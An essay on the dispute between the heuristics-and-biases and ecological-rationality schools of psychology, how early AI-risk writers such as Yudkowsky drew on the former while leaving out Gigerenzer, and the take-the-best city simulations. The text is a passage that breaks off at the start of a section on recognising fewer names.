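# Ecological rationality and the psychology behind early AI risk arguments

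## What do heuristics-and-biases and ecological rationality disagree about?

A heuristic is a rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. For example, a driver who has to visit a few dozen towns might always go next to the nearest one not yet visited. Psychologists have studied such rules closely since the early 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics-and-biases programme, which infers people's mental shortcuts from their systematic errors in logic and probability. In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his research group set up a rival programme called ecological rationality. They argue that simple heuristics often work well because they fit the environments in which people use them.

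Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others who argued in the 2000s that advanced AI could endanger humanity took much of their psychology from Tversky and Kahneman. Whether the AI risk arguments need that psychology depends on what the heuristics-and-biases and ecological rationality schools disagree about, and the two schools have never quite agreed on that.

### The standard experiment

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reported how 95 undergraduates answered a question about two hospitals. The larger hospital has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Over a year, which hospital records more days when over 60 percent of the babies born are boys? Twenty-one students chose the larger hospital, 21 chose the smaller, and 53 said the numbers would be about the same.

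The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because a small sample is more likely to stray far from the average. With exactly 15 and 45 births a day, the binomial formula gives about 55 such days a year in the small hospital and about 25 in the large one.

Most later experiments in the programme have the same form. The researchers set a problem and take a norm, or standard of correct reasoning, from logic or probability theory (here, sampling theory). They find that many people depart from the norm in the same way and infer a heuristic that would produce the departure. For the hospital problem they inferred representativeness, which means judging how probable a result is by how closely it resembles the population it comes from. A result of 60 percent boys resembles the general population equally well whatever the size of the hospital. Nobody observed the students making that comparison, and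 Tversky and Kahneman introduced the explanation with the word "presumably". In the same article they also described availability, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and anchoring, which is adjusting an estimate from some starting number.

A bias, in psychology, is a systematic departure from a stated norm. (Statisticians use the word for something else, the systematic part of a model's prediction error.)

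Other writers drew larger conclusions from these results. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes a widely discussed interpretation with "bleak implications", in which ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and rely instead on simple heuristics that often lead to wrong answers. That goes well beyond the hospital problem, which by itself shows only that most of one group of students got one question wrong.

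### Simon's scissors

Gigerenzer's programme starts from Herbert Simon's work on decision making in economics and psychology. Simon's term "bounded rationality" means good decision making with limited time, knowledge and computation. In *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986), he argued that decision makers have severely limited knowledge and computing power, and that researchers must distinguish the real world from the actor's perception of it. He also compared the mind and the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because researchers must study both to explain behaviour.

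An example from Tversky and Kahneman's article fits the image well. People judge distance partly by sharpness, so a blurrier object seems further away. In any one scene the rule has some validity, since more distant objects do look less sharp. But people who rely on the same rule in different conditions overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is very clear.

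Ecological rationality is the degree to which a heuristic fits the structure of the environment where it is used. Gigerenzer's group studies it by writing heuristics as explicit procedures, with rules for what information to look up, when to stop looking and how to decide. They call these procedures fast-and-frugal heuristics. The best known is take-the-best, which decides between options using only the best cue that distinguishes them. The group then uses mathematics and computer simulation to work out which environments a procedure predicts well in and which it predicts badly in.

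Both schools claim to build on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) described his work with Tversky as an examination of the bounded rationality of intuitive beliefs and choices. Gigerenzer (2024) objects to this use of the term in *The rationality wars*, a personal history of the debate. He says that economists took "bounded rationality" to mean finding the best option under constraints, that researchers who studied biases took it to mean irrationality, and that he introduced "ecological rationality" to recover what Simon had meant.

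A normative account states what ideal reasoning would be, a descriptive account states how people do reason, and a prescriptive account states how people should try to reason, given their limits. In the hospital problem, sampling theory gives the normative answer, the finding that 53 students saw no difference is descriptive, and advice on how a hospital clerk might avoid the mistake would be prescriptive. The psychologist Keith Stanovich later classified the sides in the debate by how large they think the gaps between these accounts are. Tversky and Kahneman took their normative standards from logic and probability theory and studied how people do reason. Gigerenzer does not accept this separation, because he thinks a finding about which heuristic succeeds in which environment already bears on how people ought to reason there.

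### The 1996 exchange: which norm applies?

In 1990 Gigerenzer gave a talk in Tversky's department at Stanford on how to make cognitive illusions disappear, and published a version of it the next year. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 with "On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions" in *Psychological Review*. "On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics", Gigerenzer's (1996) reply, directly followed it.

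Much of the exchange was about one problem. Tversky and Kahneman had described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked several statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." Samuels and colleagues recount that 89 percent of a group without statistical training ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, as did 85 percent of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. The norm here is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable.

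Gigerenzer called this norm narrow for two reasons. First, some statisticians hold that probability concerns repeated events, so for them its laws don't apply to whether one particular woman works in a bank. Second, he called the norm content-blind, because on Tversky and Kahneman's view one can know the answer without reading the description of Linda. People do read it, and they try to work out what the experimenter means. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean "plausible". "Linda is a bank teller", printed near the longer statement, can also suggest that she is not a feminist, and someone who reads it that way breaks no rule by ranking the longer statement higher. In the studies Gigerenzer cites, about 20 to 50 percent of participants seem to draw that inference, and another 10 to 20 percent seem to read "and" as "if she is a bank teller, then".

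Even at the top of both ranges, and with no overlap, the two readings cover only 70 percent of participants, while well over 80 percent broke the rule, so the ambiguity of "probable" would have to account for the rest. Kahneman and Tversky had evidence against that explanation. When participants bet on the outcome of a dice game instead of judging what was probable, they kept violating the conjunction rule at a fairly stable rate. Gigerenzer answered that the violations largely disappear in the dice problem too once the question is about frequencies. This shows that the form of a question affects the answer, but it doesn't make the bets sensible, because a bet on the less likely outcome is the worse bet whatever anyone takes "probable" to mean. Kahneman and Tversky arguably had the stronger argument on this point.

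They were less fair in calling Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism", as if he held that single events have no right answers. In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas finds a milder claim, that researchers on biases have assumed norms for single cases without arguing for them. Gigerenzer does not deny that suitable norms exist. Gigerenzer (2001) argued that anyone who wants a norm must first analyse the situation, including the group of cases that people have in mind when they judge.

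The cab problem illustrates such an analysis. Participants learn what share of a city's cabs are blue and how reliable a witness is. The witness reports that the cab in an accident was blue, and participants estimate the chance that it was. Tversky and Kahneman treated the result of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, as the one correct answer. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued that a witness trying to limit errors may become more or less ready to report "blue" depending on how common blue cabs are, so the correct answer depends on what one assumes about the witness. Birnbaum also used probability theory but disagreed with them about which model of the situation to apply it to, and that seems to be the most defensible form of Gigerenzer's complaint as well.

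### Can anyone test the heuristics?

Apart from his objection about norms, Gigerenzer argued in 1996 that representativeness, availability and anchoring are labels rather than explanations. He said they explain too little, because nobody had specified when people use each one or what steps they go through, and too much, because one of them will fit almost any result after the fact. For example, researchers attribute neglect of a base rate (how common a category is in the population) to representativeness, but if people gave the base rate too much weight, researchers could just as easily say that they had anchored on it.

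Kahneman and Tversky replied that experimenters can measure representativeness and therefore need not define it beforehand. This reply has some merit. In their 1974 article, they describe Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and report that people rank his possible occupations in exactly the same order by probability as by similarity to the stereotype. Researchers can collect the two rankings separately, and the rankings could have differed, so to that extent the hypothesis could have been proved wrong.

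The charge is stronger when it concerns the conditions under which a heuristic is used. In another experiment from the same article, participants judged the probability that a person was an engineer or a lawyer. With no description of the person, they correctly used the base rate, answering 70 percent or 30 percent depending on the make-up of the group. With a description that held no useful information, they answered 50 percent in both groups. Tversky and Kahneman reported this switch accurately, but the idea of judging by resemblance would not have led a reader to expect it, even knowing that the description fit both stereotypes equally well. A model of the process would have to explain why participants stop using the base rate.

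Kahneman and Tversky thought it unwise to make such models the main way forward for psychology, and pointed out that the Gestalt psychologists had never fully specified their rules of perception either. Gigerenzer recalls that Tversky had gone further at the Stanford talk in 1990, saying publicly that he had no theory, only empirical generalisations, which nobody could therefore refute. Gigerenzer was on the other side of the dispute, and he wrote this account from memory more than thirty years after the heated talk.

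### How often do people err outside the laboratory?

In 1967 the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles and concluded that the laws of statistics give a good first approximation to how people make inferences. Gigerenzer attributes much of the later shift toward finding errors to a change in method. For a study published in 1966, Tversky and his supervisor Ward Edwards gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials with a random device, so that they could learn from the results. Tversky's later experiments with Kahneman mostly used short written problems that gave participants no chance to learn. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues reran the engineers-and-lawyers experiment in 1988 and let participants draw the descriptions from a real urn, neglect of the base rate largely disappeared. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, a chapter on the debate and its lessons for economists,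 credits Simon and the psychologist Egon Brunswik with the underlying principle that researchers should test people under conditions representative of those in which they usually think.

Gigerenzer, with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig, also searched the literature for people who had lost money, health or years of life through incoherent judgements. More than 100 studies reported intransitive preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, such a person will keep paying to swap C for B, B for A and A for C. They found no case in which anyone had done so. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone had looked. Of more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals, a related inconsistency, only four had checked whether anyone lost out.

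Professionals also make errors in their own work. Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists trusted small samples too much, and so chose samples that were too small for their own studies. They also noted that psychologists keep trusting selection interviews even when they know the research showing that these predict poorly. Gigerenzer himself has taught about 1,000 gynaecologists. Before the lesson, about 80 percent could not work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram. After an hour's teaching with a better presentation of the numbers, almost all of them could. The two schools can agree that the doctors were wrong before the lesson, but they draw different conclusions from how quickly it worked.

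Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, the philosophers who named the debate "the rationality wars", thought the only real dispute was over how much people err. One side stressed people's errors and the other their successes, which the three did not consider much of a disagreement. Gigerenzer rejects this view because they take the norm of rationality as fixed and count departures from it, while he disputes what should count as a departure.

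### Common ground, and Gigerenzer's position now

Both schools accept that heuristics sometimes work and sometimes fail. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes them as "highly economical and usually effective", but adds that they lead to systematic and predictable errors. Gigerenzer wrote in 1996 that judgements of frequency can certainly fail, and that he wanted models that predict when. Gigerenzer (1991) credited Tversky and Kahneman's programme with making judgement under uncertainty a central topic of psychology. But he repeats the psychologist Lola Lopes's complaint that they praised heuristics in general terms and never gave an instance of one working well. The rule about blurred objects comes close to being one, but it concerns eyesight, and they went straight on to its errors.

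In his 2024 retrospective, written from the view "of a contestant, not an observer", Gigerenzer rests his case mostly on the kind of problem a person faces. Under risk, as in roulette, the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, and logic and probability theory are the right tools. Under uncertainty, as when a company launches a new product, nobody can list everything that might happen. Other problems are intractable, meaning that a best answer exists but no one can compute it. A round trip through 61 towns has more possible routes than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so a driver who heads for the nearest town can't be faulted for failing to calculate the best route. Gigerenzer cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms of expected utility and thought it ridiculous to apply them to uncertain or intractable problems. He no longer describes ecological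 rationality as truly opposed to logic. In his view, Bayes's rule, like any other tool, suits a particular environment, in this case a stable world where the past is a reliable guide.

However, the argument from uncertainty does not defend the answer of the students who misjudged the two hospitals, because their question contained every number they needed to calculate the right one. In such cases, Gigerenzer has to point instead to the wording of the question, the lack of any chance to learn, or the lack of evidence that the mistake harms anyone.

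## Why did AI risk writers adopt heuristics-and-biases, and did they ignore the rival?

The main document in this history is a book chapter on psychology by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In June 2006 he announced a draft to several mailing lists for transhumanists and AI researchers, along with a companion chapter on AI as a global risk (*Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky 2006). He called the companion chapter the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his name for AI that would be safe for humanity, and advised anyone planning to read both to start with the one on psychology.

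### What the chapter covers

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, reasoned that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so anyone who does destroy it will probably do so by mistake. He then imagined an explosive called Substance P, which a strong radio signal would set off. An adviser asks the leading expert how strong the signal must be, and the expert guesses 4,000 terawatts. The adviser then asks for limits, and the expert is 99 percent sure that the figure is above 500 terawatts and 99 percent sure that it is below 80,000. People anchor on a number they have already named, so limits obtained this way come out too close together, even though the method looks sensible and a well-known 1975 American study of reactor accidents used it.

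The chapter covers ten topics: availability, hindsight bias, rare and enormous events that nobody expected ("Black Swans"), the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring, the affect heuristic (judging something by an overall good or bad feeling about it), scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy. Yudkowsky took bystander apathy from social psychology and most of the others from the heuristics-and-biases programme. For each topic, he described experiments and applied them to global catastrophes. On scope neglect, he reported that three groups were willing to pay on average $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. He expected people's feelings about a risk to change just as little when it grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

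These experiments rest on more than one kind of norm. In the Linda problem, researchers compare people's answers with a rule of probability theory. In one study of overconfidence, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. Gigerenzer's complaint about narrow norms has little force here, because the engineers were working in their own field and their predictions were compared with the height at which the clay actually gave way.

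In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky also described how he had come to the subject. He had read a casual, unreferenced description online of a result about overconfidence, and found it so hard to believe that he asked the writer whether the experiment was real. The writer referred him to *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the 1982 anthology edited by Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Tversky. Yudkowsky thought someone should have warned him earlier. He wanted a curriculum for people who study existential risks, meaning risks to the survival of humanity, so that others would not have to find this research by accident. He also wanted any committee assessing a possible physics disaster to include at least one member, preferably a physicist, who knew how estimates go wrong.

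### Who is missing from the bibliography

The draft and its bibliography don't mention Gigerenzer, Stanovich, or Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, evolutionary psychologists who had argued that people reason well about probability when a problem has a form our ancestors would have encountered. The published chapter has more than sixty references and doesn't mention any of the four either.

Their work was not obscure. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had published a book on fast-and-frugal heuristics, *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, in 1999. The draft's bibliography even links to a copy of a paper on the affect heuristic on the web server of Gigerenzer's research centre in Berlin.

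Yudkowsky expected some readers to suspect that the experiments were badly designed. He said he had no space to answer them and referred them to the primary literature, assuring them: "The obvious manipulations have already been tried, and the results found to be robust." The published version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, keeps this sentence but omits the story of how he found the field.

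The assurance is fair for anchoring but too strong for the whole heuristics-and-biases programme. Yudkowsky cited researchers who had paid people for accuracy, warned them about the effect, or studied shoppers in front of a sign limiting them to twelve cans of soup, and found that anchoring shrank only slightly or not at all. But by 2006 Gigerenzer had been publishing manipulations that worked for more than fifteen years, including the urn version of the engineers-and-lawyers experiment. His 1991 article also covered overconfidence, the result that had drawn Yudkowsky in. Most of the overconfidence disappeared when people estimated how many of their answers were right instead of how sure they were of each one. This is a fairly obvious manipulation, though it doesn't explain the engineers' overconfidence about their embankment.

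Yudkowsky did answer one of Gigerenzer's objections to the Linda problem, without connecting it to him. He considered whether people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and replied with the dice bets, in which 65 percent of 125 students chose a sequence that could not win unless a shorter one on the list also won. He concluded that the fallacy had survived every test meant to disprove it. Yet to convince his readers that the conjunction rule is correct, he changed the wording from probabilities to frequencies, as Gigerenzer had. He asked them to imagine 1,000 women and consider how many would be bank tellers and how many would be feminist bank tellers.

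In places, Yudkowsky's own explanations resemble the rival programme's. He suggested that films distort people's forecasts because humans evolved in an environment where "there were no moving pictures" and people could safely believe whatever they saw. On this account, a habit that once suited its environment fails in a new one, an explanation that Gigerenzer or Cosmides and Tooby might also have given. He also granted that heuristics "quickly return good approximate answers in many cases", though nearly all his examples are of cases where they fail.

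Yudkowsky recommended four books at the end of the chapter. Three are the 1982 anthology, a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, and a collection that Kahneman and Tversky edited in 2000. The fourth, *Heuristics and Biases*, edited by Thomas Gilovich, Dale Griffin and Kahneman, includes a chapter by Gigerenzer and two colleagues on how good fast-and-frugal heuristics are, and another by Stanovich and Richard West on what individual differences mean for the debate about rationality. Yudkowsky cited three other chapters from this book. Readers who took his advice and read the whole book would have found the rival, but he didn't tell them that it mattered.

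Neither version suggests that he weighed Gigerenzer's case and rejected it. He probably left it out because he entered the field through its founding anthology, which predates Gigerenzer's criticism, and continued reading from there.

### Why the programme appealed

Part of the attraction was mathematical. AI theorists often describe an ideal agent as one that revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman measured people against much the same standard. Yudkowsky, who had already written an online tutorial on Bayes's rule, could therefore describe human minds and possible machine minds on one scale, with people well short of the ideal. He didn't set out this argument in the chapter, but near the end he used Bayesian decision theory to work out the value of clear thinking. If the stakes double, the value of information about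 them also doubles, and the value of the thinking needed to use that information grows in much the same way. He cited two works for this, including a 1989 AI conference paper by Eric Horvitz and colleagues on reasoning under scarce resources. Simon's concern with the time and effort that thinking takes thus entered the chapter through computer science, but Yudkowsky did not apply it to the people in the experiments.

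The programme also gave Yudkowsky an answer to a question he said people sometimes asked him: if a risk to humanity is real, why aren't more people doing something about it? He listed many possible reasons, including that nobody remembers an extinction, that people think the past was more predictable than it was and so expect few surprises from the future, and that they have seen films in which someone saves the world. They may also be looking around to see whether anyone else is alarmed, like the participants in an experiment who sat in a room filling with smoke. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those who sat with two actors pretending not to notice it did.

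Yudkowsky's use of the conjunction fallacy shows how such findings could support the case for taking extinction seriously. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 percent probability, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, which is higher than most people would guess. Humanity could die out in many different ways, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate the total risk. But people also tend to overestimate the chance that any detailed story of how AI would cause a disaster will come true. A story that needs seven independent steps, each 90 percent likely, comes true only about 48 percent of the time, and most people would guess higher. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that every added detail in a forecast is an extra burden.

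He was also careful about using psychology against opponents. He wrote that critics should first show that someone has the facts wrong, and that if the facts are right, the psychology hardly matters. He cited experiments on political attitudes by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that well-informed people were more prone to biased reasoning because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. A reader who learns a list of biases and applies it only to other people ends up worse off. So while the list of reasons may explain why people ignore a danger from AI, it can't show that the danger exists.

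AI risk writers also hoped that heuristics-and-biases research would help them think better. Yudkowsky used himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. He later decided that the most powerful technologies carried the most difficult risks, and attributed his earlier calm to the affect heuristic. He also disowned a confident forecast he had once made of when AI would arrive.

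The experiments he reported give this hope only modest support. In one, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true answer, so about 2 percent of the true answers should have fallen outside. Before training, 34 percent did, and 19 percent still did after the researchers scored people's responses, told them about earlier results and explained calibration at length. In an experiment based on a real court case, 57 percent of the people who knew that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not preventing it, and a warning about hindsight bias lowered this only to 56 percent. Yudkowsky knew that warnings and rewards often fail, and he wrote that people do not get any smarter just because the survival of humankind is at stake.

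### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2006, about three months after the August draft, the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, with support from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In 2009 he moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where any member could write and readers voted on posts and comments. Much of the later discussion of AI risk took place there, among people who had learned their psychology from Yudkowsky's posts.

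The rival came up on LessWrong before the end of the site's first year. In *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, Kaj Sotala (2009) wrote that when the site's members discussed biases, they usually treated human thinking as a "dirty, jury-rigged hack" that barely approximates the laws of probability. He then set out the view that, since nobody has the computing power to be a perfect Bayesian, the mind's methods may be an excellent use of the resources it has. He summarised a 1996 article by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, including a simulation in which take-the-best did about as well as multiple regression at picking the larger of two German cities. Sotala did not think human methods were anywhere near optimal, but he said this view deserved more attention than it had received on the site.

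This is good evidence of neglect up to that point, because it comes from a member of the community who had no wish to defend Gigerenzer. Sotala said he had come across the article as required reading for a university course on heuristics and biases. So at least one ordinary course taught the rival as part of the field, while Yudkowsky's introduction left it out.

Some of the replies applied the argument to AI. One commenter thought that Gigerenzer's argument might count against the claim that AI will overtake humans once computers match the brain's processing speed, because a properly rational system might need at least ten times as much power to cope with the real world. The first AIs might then need shortcuts and have biases of their own. Another commenter saw a problem for anyone who predicts how future AIs will behave by assuming that they will be Bayesians. Nobody in the thread developed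 these points very far, but the comments show that readers could see at once why the dispute mattered for AI.

Other commenters objected. One suspected that Gigerenzer and Goldstein had picked a problem that suited their heuristic, a reasonable worry because the article tested only one problem. Another cited a paper by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on human enhancement, which gives three reasons why evolution may leave people with poor traits: the environment has changed, evolution does not select for what people want, and it cannot produce some good designs. By that reasoning, someone can accept that heuristics were once adaptive and still expect better ones to be possible.

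In another LessWrong discussion, someone asked why the site had said so little about the dispute, and hoped to hear a good defence of Cosmides and Tooby. One user who had gone through their experiments was unimpressed, pointing out that in the version where 92 percent of students got a probability problem right, they only had to fill in a diagram with numbers from the question, and that the errors returned when the problem used percentages. Another user replied that Cosmides and Tooby were claiming less than this critic supposed, because they had reopened the question of what mechanism people use and had argued only that people are somewhat better at statistics than Tversky and Kahneman allowed.

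### Reasons for siding with Kahneman

By 2012 the case against Gigerenzer was explicit. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote on LessWrong that the site's approach to rationality was basically that of mainstream cognitive science. As evidence he quoted a handbook chapter by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who describe rationality as consistency among beliefs and choices, with Bayesian probability as the standard for degrees of belief. The choice was awkward because Stanovich counted Oaksford and Chater among those who think people reason well in the classic experiments. Psychologists can apparently share the Bayesian standard and still disagree about how far people fall short of it.

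A commenter replied that the psychologist Steven Pinker had persuaded him more than the heuristics-and-biases side had. One of Pinker's examples was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely next time. This is a mistake at a roulette table, where spins are independent, but many events outside casinos are not.

Muehlhauser answered that Pinker and Gigerenzer both miss the difference between normative and prescriptive accounts. Neither people nor machines can calculate everything by Bayes's rule, so using simple heuristics is often the best practical advice, but the rule still defines the right answer. He planned to say this in a paper and to cite Gigerenzer for the heuristics. He also listed published criticisms by Stanovich and others that he thought Gigerenzer had still not answered.

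This was a considered rejection by someone who knew the literature, but the reply is weaker than it looks. Gigerenzer knows the distinction between the two accounts and rejects it. Pinker's example does not depend on that distinction, because if events are not independent, the correct Bayesian answer is different. Muehlhauser keeps Gigerenzer's heuristics as useful tools but leaves out his argument about norms.

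Two years later, in *The Rationality Wars*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2014) asked LessWrong's members whether they agreed that people are massively flawed. He thought this idea was something of a cornerstone for the community, as the names "Less Wrong" and "Overcoming Bias" suggested. Schubert himself sided with Tversky and Kahneman. He wrote that they had never doubted that heuristics are often useful, and had shown only that heuristics lead people astray in many natural situations. He called Gigerenzer's claims that heuristics are rational in a strong sense "wildly overblown". He also relied on Stanovich's argument that some intelligent people consistently avoid the classic errors, which suggests that the textbook answers are right.

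Schubert added that Kahneman's side is in one way more hopeful, because people who reason badly might improve a great deal, while people who already reason well have little to gain. The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that grew out of the LessWrong community, assumed in its workshops that people could improve this much. This hope helps to explain why the heuristics-and-biases programme appealed to people who wanted to improve themselves, but it is not evidence that the programme is correct. The contrast is also unfair to Gigerenzer, since the gynaecologists he taught improved enormously after an hour's lesson.

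He was more open to defending people by asking what evidence they had. In one study, researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent!" Those who agreed guessed that 63.5 percent of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed 23.3 percent. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Schubert quoted an earlier post by Sotala, which described a reply from Dawes and a colleague. They pointed out that a person's own choice is evidence about other people. If someone starts by treating every share of agreeing students from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, Bayes's rule gives an expected share of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds, after they see one student agree, and one-third after they see one refuse. The students' guesses are quite close to these figures. A commenter objected that nobody reaches university knowing only one person's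 behaviour, which is true and weakens the defence. But Dawes, a leading researcher on biases whose textbook Yudkowsky had recommended, reached this result without giving up the Bayesian standard.

Commenters on Schubert's post also returned to norms. One user compared people who deny that biases are errors with a chip maker defending the faulty Pentium processor, which got certain divisions wrong, by saying it worked exactly as built. Another replied that the Pentium was supposed to meet a published standard for arithmetic, and that rationality has no such standard. Someone then suggested the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as the standard. These are consistency conditions, and anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility. The axioms deal with gambles whose probabilities are known, and Gigerenzer accepts the usual mathematics there as well. They don't determine what probability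 a forecaster should give to a disaster caused by a kind of machine that nobody has built yet.

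## How can ignoring information make a judgement more accurate?

Most defences of heuristics are about saving effort. Gathering and processing information takes time, so people may reasonably accept a rougher answer to get one sooner. Psychologists call this the accuracy–effort trade-off, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both accepted some version of it. Gigerenzer makes a stronger claim, that a rule which ignores some information can give more accurate answers than a method that uses all of it, even when information takes no effort to get and there is unlimited time to think. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) call this a less-is-more effect. They mean that past some point more information or calculation makes answers worse, not that people judge best when they know least.

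If they are right, some heuristics are more than low-effort substitutes for a better method, and finding that people ignore evidence isn't enough to show that they reason badly. The claim rests mainly on two simple algorithms and computer simulations of how well they perform.

### Take-the-best and the recognition heuristic

Take-the-best is a procedure for deciding which of two things has more of some quantity, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person doesn't know the populations but knows some facts about the cities, and each kind of fact is a cue. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it distinguishes between the options. For example, when only one of two German cities has a football team in the top division, that city is larger 87 percent of the time, so the cue's validity is 0.87.

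Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out the steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess. If you have heard of both, go on to step 2.
2. Take the cue with the highest validity and recall what you know about it for each city.
3. If one city has the feature, and the other lacks it or you don't know whether it has it, stop and choose the city with the feature.
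4. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

Suppose neither city is the national capital, which is the most valid cue, but one of them once hosted a major exposition, which is the next most valid. The person chooses that city and stops. The other city may have a football team, a university and a station on the main railway line, but the person never checks those cues. Psychologists call a rule like this noncompensatory because no amount of weaker evidence can outweigh the first cue that distinguishes the options.

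Step 1 on its own is the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, define its validity as R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives across all pairs in which a person recognises one option and not the other. The heuristic is useful only where recognition correlates with the quantity being judged. It often does, because large cities and rich universities come up more in newspapers and conversation, so a stranger is more likely to have heard of them. Where recognition is unrelated to the quantity, the heuristic does no better than chance.

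Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had the larger population. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did all the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. That sample is too small to prove much, but Goldstein and Gigerenzer also cite a larger study in which 50 Turkish students who knew very little about English football correctly forecast 63 percent of 32 English cup matches, compared with 66 percent for 54 British students. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that the recognition heuristic predicted the 2003 and 2005 Wimbledon matches at least as well as the official world rankings did.

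### The city tournament

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They used nine cues, with validities ranging from 1.00 for being the national capital to 0.51 for having been in East Germany. The capital cue never points to the smaller city, but it is rarely useful because it distinguishes the cities in only 2 percent of pairs.

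They then simulated people who recognised between 0 and 83 of the cities and knew between 0 and 100 percent of the cue values for the ones they recognised. There were 500 people for each combination, and each person answered all 3,403 questions, giving about 858 million answers. In a pilot study, 26 University of Chicago students had recognised the larger city in about 80 percent of the pairs where they recognised only one, so the researchers set the simulated people's recognition validity to 0.8.

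Colleagues in statistics and economics suggested rival methods that use all the cues. Two simplified versions of take-the-best also took part.

| Method | How it chooses | Average correct | Correct when people know every cue value for the cities they recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | First cue that distinguishes, in order of validity | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted tallying | Adds up positive cues, weighted by validity | 65.8% | 69.3% |
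| Multiple regression | Fits weights that allow for overlap between cues | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | Counts positive cues | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Weighted linear model | Like weighted tallying, but subtracts for negative cues | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Unit-weight linear model | Positive cues minus negative cues | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Minimalist | First cue that distinguishes, in random order | 64.7% | 67.4% |
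| Take-the-last | Starts with the cue that settled the previous question | 64.5% | 67.5% |

The top four methods practically tied on accuracy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein declared take-the-best the winner because it also used the least information of the four, looking up an average of 5.9 out of 20 possible cue values per question. They called the result an existence proof that a method can do well in a real environment without meeting the classical standards of rational inference, which a tie is enough to show.

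The two linear models did badly because they subtract points for each feature a city lacks, and most German cities lack most of the nine features. A city that a person knew something about could therefore score lower than one the person had never heard of. When the researchers made both models choose the recognised city first, the whole gap disappeared, so their poor results had little to do with weighing evidence. The minimalist uses the cues in random order and still comes within about one percentage point of the best methods, so the choice of method did not matter very much on this problem.

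In an early run of the contest, the researchers presented the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the largest city against each of the others, and take-the-last beat every other strategy by about 10 points. It was benefiting from the order of the questions, so they shuffled the pairs and ran the whole competition again.

The tournament also did not measure how well the methods predicted new cases. Regression got its weights from the actual populations of the same 83 cities it was then tested on, whereas people usually learn from some cases and then judge others.

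### When recognising fewer names helps

Take-the-best reached its highest score in these simulations, about 77 percent, with people who did not recognise all the cities. A little arithmetic shows why.

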